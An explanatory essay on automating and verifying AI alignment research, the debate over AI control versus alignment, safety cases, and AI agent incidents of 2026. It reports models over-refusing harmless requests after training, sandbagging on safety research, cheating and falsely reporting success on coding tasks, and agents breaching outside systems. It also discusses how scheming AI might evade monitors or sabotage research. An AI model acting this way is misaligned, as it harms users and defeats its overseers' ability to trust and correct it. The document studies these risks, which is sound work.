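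The checkers can have bugs too. Lean's creator de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's proof checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and proved that its method of checking is sound. Claude also helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that con-leche checked, but the result doesn't depend on con-leche alone. Lean's official checker confirmed the soundness proof, and checkers written by other people gave the same result on the Riemann hypothesis. Con-leche has a version in a second programming language, because the same hidden bug is very unlikely to affect both. Nuclear engineers also use diversity to guard against common-cause failures.

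People can even let an AI run the checks, provided that others can repeat them. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes using Claude to run a separate check on a university's computers. The check found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could rerun them.

### Was it the right statement?

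A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks an AI to prove that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that discards every name and returns an empty list would meet this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless, because the statement didn't also require the output to contain the same names as the input.

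The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described a formal statement of it for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before the proof existed. Whoever produced the proof therefore had no say in what it had to prove, which is a kind of separation of duties.

Other AI-written mathematics has had less scrutiny. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It recommends running several tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for many of the papers.

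Software is harder to verify than famous theorems because someone has to decide what each program should do. If an AI proved that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, the guarantee would be valuable, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program gives the right answers.

As proofs become easier to produce, people will need to spend more of their time on the statements being proved. If the same AI writes both the statement and the proof, someone should read the statement carefully, because it is the one part the computer can't check.

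A valid proof may also be hard to learn from. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of several AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Mathematicians can use the theorem anyway, but an AI company might be less comfortable with a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands, since it would be hard to tell when the method might stop working.

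### Ten failures with a score

Safety researchers rarely have a theorem to prove, so they usually measure behaviour instead. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give a full account of the August study in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures. These included sycophancy, deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a document. The agents worked on one failure at a time:

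1. Four AI "librarians" surveyed the existing research.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Each approved method trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents used the shared scores to plan their next attempts. This went on for up to 48 hours.

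The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. If a model scored 60% on a benchmark before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for most failures and combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to do well. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

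They also kept one benchmark in files that the agents' accounts had no permission to read. This ordinary control measure improved the research. Limiting access can't make an agent think well, but it makes a good score more meaningful by preventing the agent from seeing the answers.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours for each idea.

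### What the agents achieved

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. On all seven failures that people had worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

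On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. These figures overstate the difference because the agents' figure is for the best of many attempts, while the human figure averages the ideas of six people who couldn't test and revise their work. Anthropic adds that Claude's best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct contest, and suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

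In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, nearly matching the released model's 72%. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to build an alignment MVP, but the result covers only the failures the researchers had thought to measure.

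### What a score can miss

Chen and colleagues also tested the agents with only one benchmark to improve. In a run on hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and widened the gap by about 12% on a third. The agents had raised their score on one test without fixing the problem it was meant to measure.

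Some scores also reward making a model useless, because a model that refuses nearly everything will rarely help with harmful requests. In one experiment, a separate check tended to reject the methods that scored best on two of the three benchmarks because they made the model refuse too much. One trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Without that check, the agents might have reported such a model as a great success.

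The main study checked whether training damaged a model's other abilities, but the check was fairly weak and could rule out only large losses. Models became worse at following detailed instructions after training on each of the ten failures, and for five of them the score fell by roughly 10 to 12 points. These models still passed because the check's samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

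A higher score did not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues tested several of the deception methods with an open-ended audit, in which another AI invents new situations and rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A method near the bottom of the ranking got 8.1, one in the middle got 5.4, and the top method got 5.7. They tested too few methods to know whether safety stops improving past the middle of the ranking, but a company shouldn't assume that the top method is the safest.

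Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, but in none that the study reported as its best. However, the monitor and the agents used the same AI model, so they could have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

They list other limits. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The strongest researchers at leading companies, given more time, might have done better than the 28. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment much slower. An earlier version of the paper had "reliably" in its title, but the later title drops the word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

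### When nobody can mark the work

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider research that has no such score. They argue that automated alignment research could lead people to believe that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the agents is scheming.

The concern here is with hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. Hardly anyone can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people can easily tell whether it does. It is much harder to judge how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large model that a company wants to use.

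Researchers in many sciences recover from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. In alignment, a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the error.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make such errors too, but they give several reasons why an AI's errors could be harder to catch. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Reviewers penalise the errors they notice, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would never think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

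Agents also produce far more research than people do, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Eventually, agents may use arguments that people cannot follow. Because many agents share weights and training data, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

### Ten reassuring studies

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming but depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much this shared dependence could matter.

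Suppose a company initially thinks its new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Its agents run ten studies, and each finds no sign of scheming. A model that isn't scheming would always get this result, while a scheming model would get it half the time.

1. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a 0.5¹⁰ chance of passing all ten, or about 1 in 1,000. The chance that the model is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.
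2. Now suppose that all ten studies assume a scheming model would give itself away in its written reasoning, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every study. Its overall chance of passing all ten is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10%.
3. The chance that the model is scheming is then 0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 1), or about 9%.

The true risk is about ninety times what the company would calculate if it overlooked the shared assumption, even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake. Ten more studies of the same kind would lower the risk only from 9.2% to 9.1%. But a single study of the assumption itself would lower it to about 1% if it cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%.

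In practice, nobody would know the 10% figure, and people may not even notice that the studies share an assumption. They could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then they would have to trust the agent's judgement.

### How much this should worry a company

Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often such errors occur. Their evidence from current systems is about mistakes that people caught. For instance, they cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, which supports their case but doesn't show how many subtler errors get past reviewers. Those would be very hard to count.

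Their argument is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, who cite it as a reason to start with failures that benchmarks can measure. But even that study relied on human judgement to choose the benchmarks, and someone would still have to decide what a better score means for a model in real use. As agents take over more of the research, they may begin to design the benchmarks too, and a flaw in a benchmark could then affect every later study that relies on it.

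Two main approaches might make agents more trustworthy on hard-to-supervise tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that the good behaviour carries over. Or they could break a hard question into easier ones, for example by having two AIs debate it while a person judges the point they disagree on. Bowkis and colleagues think both approaches have serious unsolved problems. If people can't judge the hard task, they can't directly check whether the good behaviour carried over. Breaking up a question will still leave some parts that need difficult judgement, and the answers may be correlated in ways that make them hard to combine.

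Researchers can study these problems now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help on questions that experts can already answer, to see which methods lead them to the right conclusions. They also suggest an exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to try to find them.

Control can support good research in limited ways. A company can keep test data away from its agents, require them to write down their methods before they see results, and give the same question to models from different developers. These measures make some kinds of cheating and some shared errors less likely. But those models may have learned from much of the same data, and the same people may review all their work. John Wentworth's objection to control research starts from a similar worry, that AI will produce alignment research that looks right but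 is wrong.

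## Does control address the risks that matter most?

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), Wentworth argues that "slop", his term for research that looks right but is wrong, is a much bigger danger than scheming. He claims that most of the risk would remain even if control worked, not that control is infeasible.

### Slop or scheming

Wentworth divides the future into two stages. First, a company builds AI of roughly human ability that can speed up research. Later, someone builds a superintelligence, which Wentworth expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people have already solved some hard technical problems. Control applies to the first stage, but in most of his scenarios nobody dies in that stage. The early AI does harm by leading the company to mistakenly believe it has solved those technical problems.

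In the story he considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks its new AI how to align a superintelligence and gets a plausible answer. The team can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, and all its experience is with weaker models. The team accepts the answer, the company goes ahead, and the answer turns out to be wrong. The AI wasn't scheming, so a monitor looking for sabotage would have found nothing.

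Some of his variations are harder to guard against than the original. The team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get arguments with subtle flaws, because satisfying the team is easier than solving the problem. Or someone might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its answer could still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues have since argued more fully that research by honest AIs could mislead people in this way.

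Wentworth thinks adding more stages doesn't fix the plan. If several generations of AI come before superintelligence, each has to work out how to align the next, and people have to get the first generation to start that chain successfully. He also doubts that lessons from controlling early AI would carry over to later models. A future model's written reasoning might resemble the records of a simulated society. Nobody could read much of it, and some members would probably be discussing deception even if the society as a whole were well aligned.

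Shlegeris replied that stopping early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale is "quite robustly good", and that anyone who wants to ignore the problem should have to explain why. He admitted that he had never justified a figure for how important this is, which would require forecasting complicated events, such as whether an escaped AI would push companies into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have delayed.

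Shlegeris also conceded part of Wentworth's point. He counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as a control problem, but not getting it out of an honest one, though he would like people to work on that too. Control researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes, even though his definition is broader. The slop in Wentworth's main story still falls outside it.

The two problems still overlap, because slop is probably harder to fix if the AI producing it is also scheming. Shlegeris gave the example of a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out. A company worried about lies could ask the AI twice, in different words, and demand an explanation each time. He thought that even an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would struggle to give the same wrong answer twice with consistent explanations. The objection in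 the thread was that a good liar would make a natural mistake, or repeat one that most experts already believe, rather than pick a random number, so its two answers would agree.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the crux of their disagreement but never debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. In Wentworth's view, scheming might not arise by default, for instance, or reading the AI's reasoning might be enough to catch it.

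Evidence since then doesn't clearly favour either of them. The OpenAI model that quietly did worse work on some safety research isn't clearly a case of either slop or scheming, because hiding poor work doesn't show that a model is pursuing a long-term plan against the company.

### A toy model

One commenter under Wentworth's essay liked the two-stage picture but wanted numbers in it, and made some up. Suppose early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that ends the story, and later AI has a 99% chance if people get that far. Humanity's chance of surviving both stages is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter then imagined two ways to spend an extra billion dollars:

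- **On control**, it halves the early risk to 5%. Survival rises to 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%.
- **On alignment**, it cuts the later risk to 98%. Survival rises to 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%.

Alignment adds eighteen times as much. The commenter still recommended spending both billions, because even control's 0.05 percentage points would be worth the money when everyone's survival is at stake. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks control is worthless, but it is less helpful for deciding how to spend a single billion.

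The ranking can change if later AI is less dangerous. If the later risk is 50%, the chance of survival starts at 45%. Control raises it to 47.5%, while alignment work that takes one percentage point off the later risk raises it to only 45.9%. The two options break even at a later risk of 82%. On these assumptions, alignment is the better choice above that level, where the commenter's estimate falls, and control is the better choice below it.

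But a billion dollars need not always buy one percentage point. The commenter's own rule was that the money roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on. Cutting a risk from 99% to 98% roughly doubles those odds, and so does cutting one from 10% to 5%. Under the same rule, a later risk of 50% would fall to 33%, and one of 20% to 11%.

| Later risk | Survival with no extra spending | With control | With alignment, one point off the later risk | With alignment, odds doubled |
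|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 45.9% | 60% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 72.9% | 80% |

With doubled odds, alignment comes out ahead in every row, and control would do better only if the later risk fell below the early one. The choice between them therefore depends not only on how dangerous superintelligence is, but also on how much safety the same spending would produce in each field, which nobody has measured.

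The model also assumes that control has no effect on the later risk, which advocates of control hope is false. If research by controlled AIs cut the later risk from 99% to 98.5%, survival would be about 1.4%, and control would have achieved more than half of what alignment did. A small effect in the other direction would matter just as much. If control somehow raised the later risk to 99.1%, survival would fall to 0.86%, slightly worse than with no extra spending.

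### Losing the warning shots

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks control could well have such an effect. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), he argues that the world is already quite hard to take over, because governments, armies and rival companies would resist an AI that tried. In most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, he thinks society would have stopped it anyway, after some visible damage. He expects moderate-sized incidents of this kind, called "warning shots", to make people take the danger seriously.

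A company that catches the AI internally has a strong incentive to play the incident down. Kulveit expects it to issue a vague statement that its safety systems worked as designed, and expects no one to act as a result. He points to aviation, where it took fatal accidents to bring known problems under public regulation. Without the accidents, some companies would have fixed the problems and others would not have.

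He later compared control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every year, five years and ten years, but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the fifty-year flood does more damage than it would have done without the dam.

A defender of control replied to him in the comments that it would be surprising if the best way to gather evidence of misaligned AI were to avoid looking for it. The defender argued that, apart from escape, the most dangerous things an AI could do inside a company would never become visible outside it. Only the company could catch an AI that secretly ran an unmonitored copy of itself or sabotaged the training of its successor. The defender also doubted that a capable AI would cause obvious public damage before it had a realistic chance of winning, and by then the warning would come too late.

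They differ most on this last point. Kulveit expects incidents to range smoothly from small to catastrophic, and control to remove the small and medium ones. His example was Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which unsettled people outside the industry in 2023. He guessed that proper control would have prevented the episode. The defender didn't expect more incidents like it, and doubted that Sydney had done much to make society respond.

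The events of 2026 fit Kulveit's spectrum fairly well, since AI agents caused visible trouble long before they could take over anything. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the public reaction to even these relatively small harms as "fierce". They also say that known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, more care by OpenAI would also have prevented one of the clearest warnings the public has had.

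His prediction about companies looks weaker. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after its monitoring caught the chatbot incident in September, and the incident became public. But the Hugging Face break-in had already put OpenAI under pressure, so this episode doesn't show how a company would behave if control had worked from the start and nobody outside was paying attention.

Another critic objected that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he wasn't asking anyone to create warning shots. Still, a company that left out a safeguard for his reasons would be risking other people's safety, and it couldn't know that the incident would stay medium-sized. Requiring companies to publish what their safeguards catch would address much of his worry at far less risk, though not all of it, because a report about a prevented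 accident rarely frightens people as much as an actual accident.

The philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* presents a more general version of the argument. It assumes that AI will inevitably fail at some point, that a more powerful AI will do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails. Under those assumptions, safety work does more harm than good on average. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that failure is inevitable, because if people can use the extra time to prevent the final failure, they should delay it.

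### Speeding up the wrong research

A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued to Shlegeris that if control makes it safe to use AI for alignment research, it also makes it safe to use the same AI to build a stronger one. The commenter asked why the gap between safety and capability wouldn't stay the same or grow. Shlegeris accepted that the objection might be right, but thought it would also count against anything that gives AI companies more options at that stage, and against most alignment plans that don't include a pause.

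His positive case was that companies will face trade-offs between safety and usefulness, and that making those trade-offs less painful is a good bet. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* spells out an assumption behind this argument, that the developer is rushed but reasonable. Such a developer will adopt more safeguards if they reduce usefulness less. The essay acknowledges that the model is a poor guide to some other situations, since how much a safeguard reduces usefulness may not be the main factor in whether it is politically feasible.

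How much control research speeds up AI development is partly an empirical question. In the discussion under *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, a supporter of control guessed that AI progress would be perhaps 5% faster if everyone who might work on control worked on capabilities instead. Control research itself should speed up progress far less than that. The supporter made an exception for AIs that scheme so obviously that nobody could use them productively without control. Control would make these AIs usable, so companies would use them more.

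The same discussion raised the worry that control creates false comfort, so that a company keeps building stronger models after its safeguards are no longer adequate. The supporter agreed that control might become an excuse for this, but thought such a company would have found another excuse. That may be true of a reckless company, but it is less convincing for one whose leaders are undecided and have just heard from their safety team that the safeguards are adequate.

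An example shows why the pace of capability research matters. Suppose people need ten years of research to learn how to align the next generation of AI, but a company will build that generation in five. The alignment research will be only half finished when the new AI arrives. If AI makes alignment and capability research both five times as fast, the new generation arrives in one year, and the alignment research is still half finished. But if the company waits one more year, people can finish the alignment research with AI help, whereas an extra year without that help would only have taken them from 50% to 60% of the way.

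Automated safety research doesn't close the gap by itself if capability research speeds up equally, but it makes each year of delay much more valuable. Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* similarly describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the development of stronger AI and another in which it speeds up the work that keeps people safe. In a comment on his essay about automating alignment research, he said it was very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate, which would give the first loop the advantage.

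He therefore wants capability restraint, which *Paths and waystations in AI safety* defines as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AIs do most or all of the alignment work, "it still matters how much time they ..."

Control can't provide that restraint. One participant in the dialogue *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* pointed out that the people with the earliest access to a powerful AI will have strong local incentives to resist a coordinated slowdown, and could use the AI to do so. Advocates of control already admit that it isn't a complete plan, and some critics would think better of it if those advocates always called for a pause as well.

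### A case for control without superintelligence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan view control much more favourably, though they don't share most of these fears. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to transformative technologies like electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that extra investment in control is more likely to be effective than extra investment in alignment.

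Kapoor and Narayanan noticed that many AI safety researchers saw the incident as a failure of alignment that would get worse as models learned to reason covertly, while many security professionals thought the company had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the security professionals, but they don't think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want better research on control, usable tools that put existing research into practice, and changes inside companies so that people adopt the tools. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

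Recent events led them to admit that they were too confident companies would take basic control precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. The first admission strengthens their case for spending more on control, since it suggests that companies have left easy improvements undone. The second makes it less certain that control can keep up, though they remain cautiously optimistic that it can with enough investment.

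The AI Futures Project rejects that optimism. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, agrees that control is valuable early on and might even work indefinitely if AI stayed weak. But the group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and far surpass human ability. It argues that ordinary security works against ordinary criminals, but an adversarial superintelligence would be more like a hostile intelligence service. Even the CIA, which surely has excellent computer security, has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies.

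Alignment researcher Mark Xu uses almost the same comparison to argue for more control in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*. Xu describes a hedge fund that hires loyal people and treats them well, but lets them take its trading strategies home on a USB stick. Other funds, Xu says, would think its managers were idiots. The two examples are compatible, but neither shows whether an AI company needs alignment or control more.

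Wentworth's scenario challenges a different part of Kapoor and Narayanan's view. They would identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They also believe that AI's bad behaviour will keep becoming visible, as it did in 2026, while it is still far from causing serious harm. A wrong answer to a question about aligning superintelligence wouldn't become visible that early, and no specific defence would stop it. Kulveit agrees with them that small failures will come before large ones, but he fears that control would hide the small ones.

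### How much effort each should get

People who have estimated the right balance between alignment and control work disagree less than their arguments suggest. Xu guessed that readers of the post should, as a group, split their effort almost equally between the two. Alec's *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* recommends about eight times as much alignment work as control work. Alec roughly estimates that 20% to 25% of technical safety researchers already work on alignment and 5% to 6% on control, a ratio of about four to one.

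Alec's main argument is that extra control work only slightly extends the useful period. Control matters most for an AI that could take over without it, and such an AI is by definition a very capable opponent. Each improvement in the safeguards has to hold against an even more capable AI. Alignment researchers face difficult problems with algorithms and training data, but they don't have to outwit an opponent.

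Commenters thought this missed some of control's advantages. An AI too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research, so control becomes useful earlier than Alec allows. Control researchers can also test their safeguards when they are needed, in the setting where a company will use them. One commenter argued that alignment faces the harder adversarial problem, because training pushes a model to exploit any flaw in how people specify what they want.

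Another commenter preferred a ratio of three or four to one between alignment and control work, partly because AI companies already have commercial reasons to improve alignment, so outsiders add less by working on it. Alec agreed and had not allowed for this. The eight-to-one figure was meant to cover the whole field, including the companies. If the companies put sixteen times as much effort into alignment as into control, an equally productive group of outsiders would need a ratio of only about five to one to bring the whole field to eight to one.

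## How could anyone show that control is good enough?

When a company wants to use a new model for its research, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries often answer that kind of question with a structured argument called a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that it could also work for the most advanced AI models, whether companies adopt it voluntarily or governments require it.

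### The parts of a safety case

A cable car operator, for example, might claim that a cabin can safely carry 40 people in winds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. The operator argues that the cable can bear several times that weight, and that staff stop the cabins when the wind gets too strong. Its evidence is load tests, inspection records and checks on the wind gauge. It also states its assumptions, such as that the cable rusts no faster than the manufacturer predicted, and lists the conditions that would void the case, such as a lightning strike on the cable. After a strike, the cable car has to stay closed until somebody has inspected it, even if it seems to run normally.

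Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then specify the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider harm from using the system as intended and leave out deliberate attacks. A safety case for AI control has to include those attacks because the possible attacker is the AI inside the boundary, and unlike an ordinary component, it might learn when it will be inspected.

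### A case for fifty research agents

Suppose a company wants fifty agents to spend three months cleaning training data and testing the results on small models, all on an isolated cluster. In outline, its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the three months, there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agents get a model's weights out of the company or tampered data into a large training run. |
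| Argument | The agents have no route to the weights or the internet. People check every dataset before a large run uses it. Staff can stop all fifty agents within a minute. |
| Evidence | Hired attackers with the agents' access made 60 attempts to get out, and all failed. Engineers planted tampered documents, and reviewers found nine in ten. Staff practised the shutdown at night. |
| Assumptions | The model is no better at hacking than the attackers. It showed its real abilities in testing. |
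| Voided by | A new model, wider access, a gap in the logs, or a newly discovered flaw in the isolation software. |

The evidence is far too weak to support the number in the claim. If 60 independent attempts all fail, the company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of such attempts would succeed, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 5%. To say with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would succeed, it would need about 3,000 failed attempts. The company would do better to drop the number and rely on the cluster's physical layout, since the cluster has no connection to the outside.

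The check for tampering is the weakest step. Engineers can plant only the tricks they have thought of, so catching nine in ten of those is poor evidence that reviewers would catch others. This step also matters a great deal because any tampering the reviewers miss will end up in the next model.

The assumption about the model's real abilities is also doubtful. OpenAI has found one of its models quietly doing worse work on some safety research, so a model that scores low on a hacking test might still be able to hack.

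Writing all this down at least shows the company where to narrow its claim. The company could let the agents delete documents but not edit them, which leaves far fewer ways to tamper. It could also have a different developer's model clean the same data and have people look at every document on which the two disagree.

### OpenAI's guidelines

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as the ones in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

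The documents have to cover alignment training, isolation and live monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, describes what happens next:

1. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to respond to it.
2. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
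3. The leaders in charge of the run are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could void the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause all the runs it affects.

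After a serious incident, OpenAI intends to investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so it can undo the effects. Such tracing is especially useful for automated research, where one model's flaws can pass into the next.

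These guidelines compare well with the industry's earlier record. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. But although auditors get enough access to check the case, only OpenAI employees can veto a run at the company. OpenAI was also still implementing the guidelines when it published them, so they are evidence of what the company intends to do.

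Westover (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's blog. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will have to judge confusing arguments under heavy pressure to let the work continue. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

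This objection is strongest against broad claims, such as the claim that a model is safe for every employee to use with full access to the company's code. It is weaker against the safety case for fifty isolated agents, which depends mostly on what the agents can access. But companies also want to use their best models for broad purposes.

### Three incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how AI companies behave when a safeguard fails.

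In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher rules for AI.

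In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

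The Hugging Face break-in, also in July, did more damage because the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure too, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the agents, but the incident was public before the end of the month. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also widened its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

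None of these was a catastrophe. The delays are more worrying than the damage, because a system that can stop an agent within 35 seconds is of little use if the company takes two months to notice a problem. In the Medicare case, though, OpenAI may have known about the breach for some time before it told the government. That would be a failure of disclosure, which better monitoring wouldn't fix.

All three affected companies or agencies were outsiders with some reason to complain in public. An agent that tampers with a training run inside an AI company has no such victim, so the delay could easily be longer in that case.

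### Why a clean record is weak evidence

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of which happened in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anyone judging the company by its public record at the start of July would have missed the Medicare breach and probably most of the other cases.

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when the company is better at noticing incidents. Suppose agents cause five serious incidents in a year, and the company has an independent 10% chance of noticing each. It will notice none of them, and so have a clean record, 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If its chance of noticing each incident is 50%, it will have a clean record only 3% of the time. A company that wants credit for its clean record should first show that it can catch incidents, for example by staging some without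 telling the people who do the monitoring.

Even excellent monitoring can't detect something that hasn't happened yet, such as the first move of a scheming AI that is waiting for its chance. The monitoring record also covers only past models and permissions, and a company might change both next week.

Rewarding clean records can backfire. Westover worries that if regulators delay a model whenever it looks dangerous, companies will have less reason to test it in situations where it might misbehave. The company that looks hardest for problems would then appear the most dangerous.

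### What outside assessors can and cannot see

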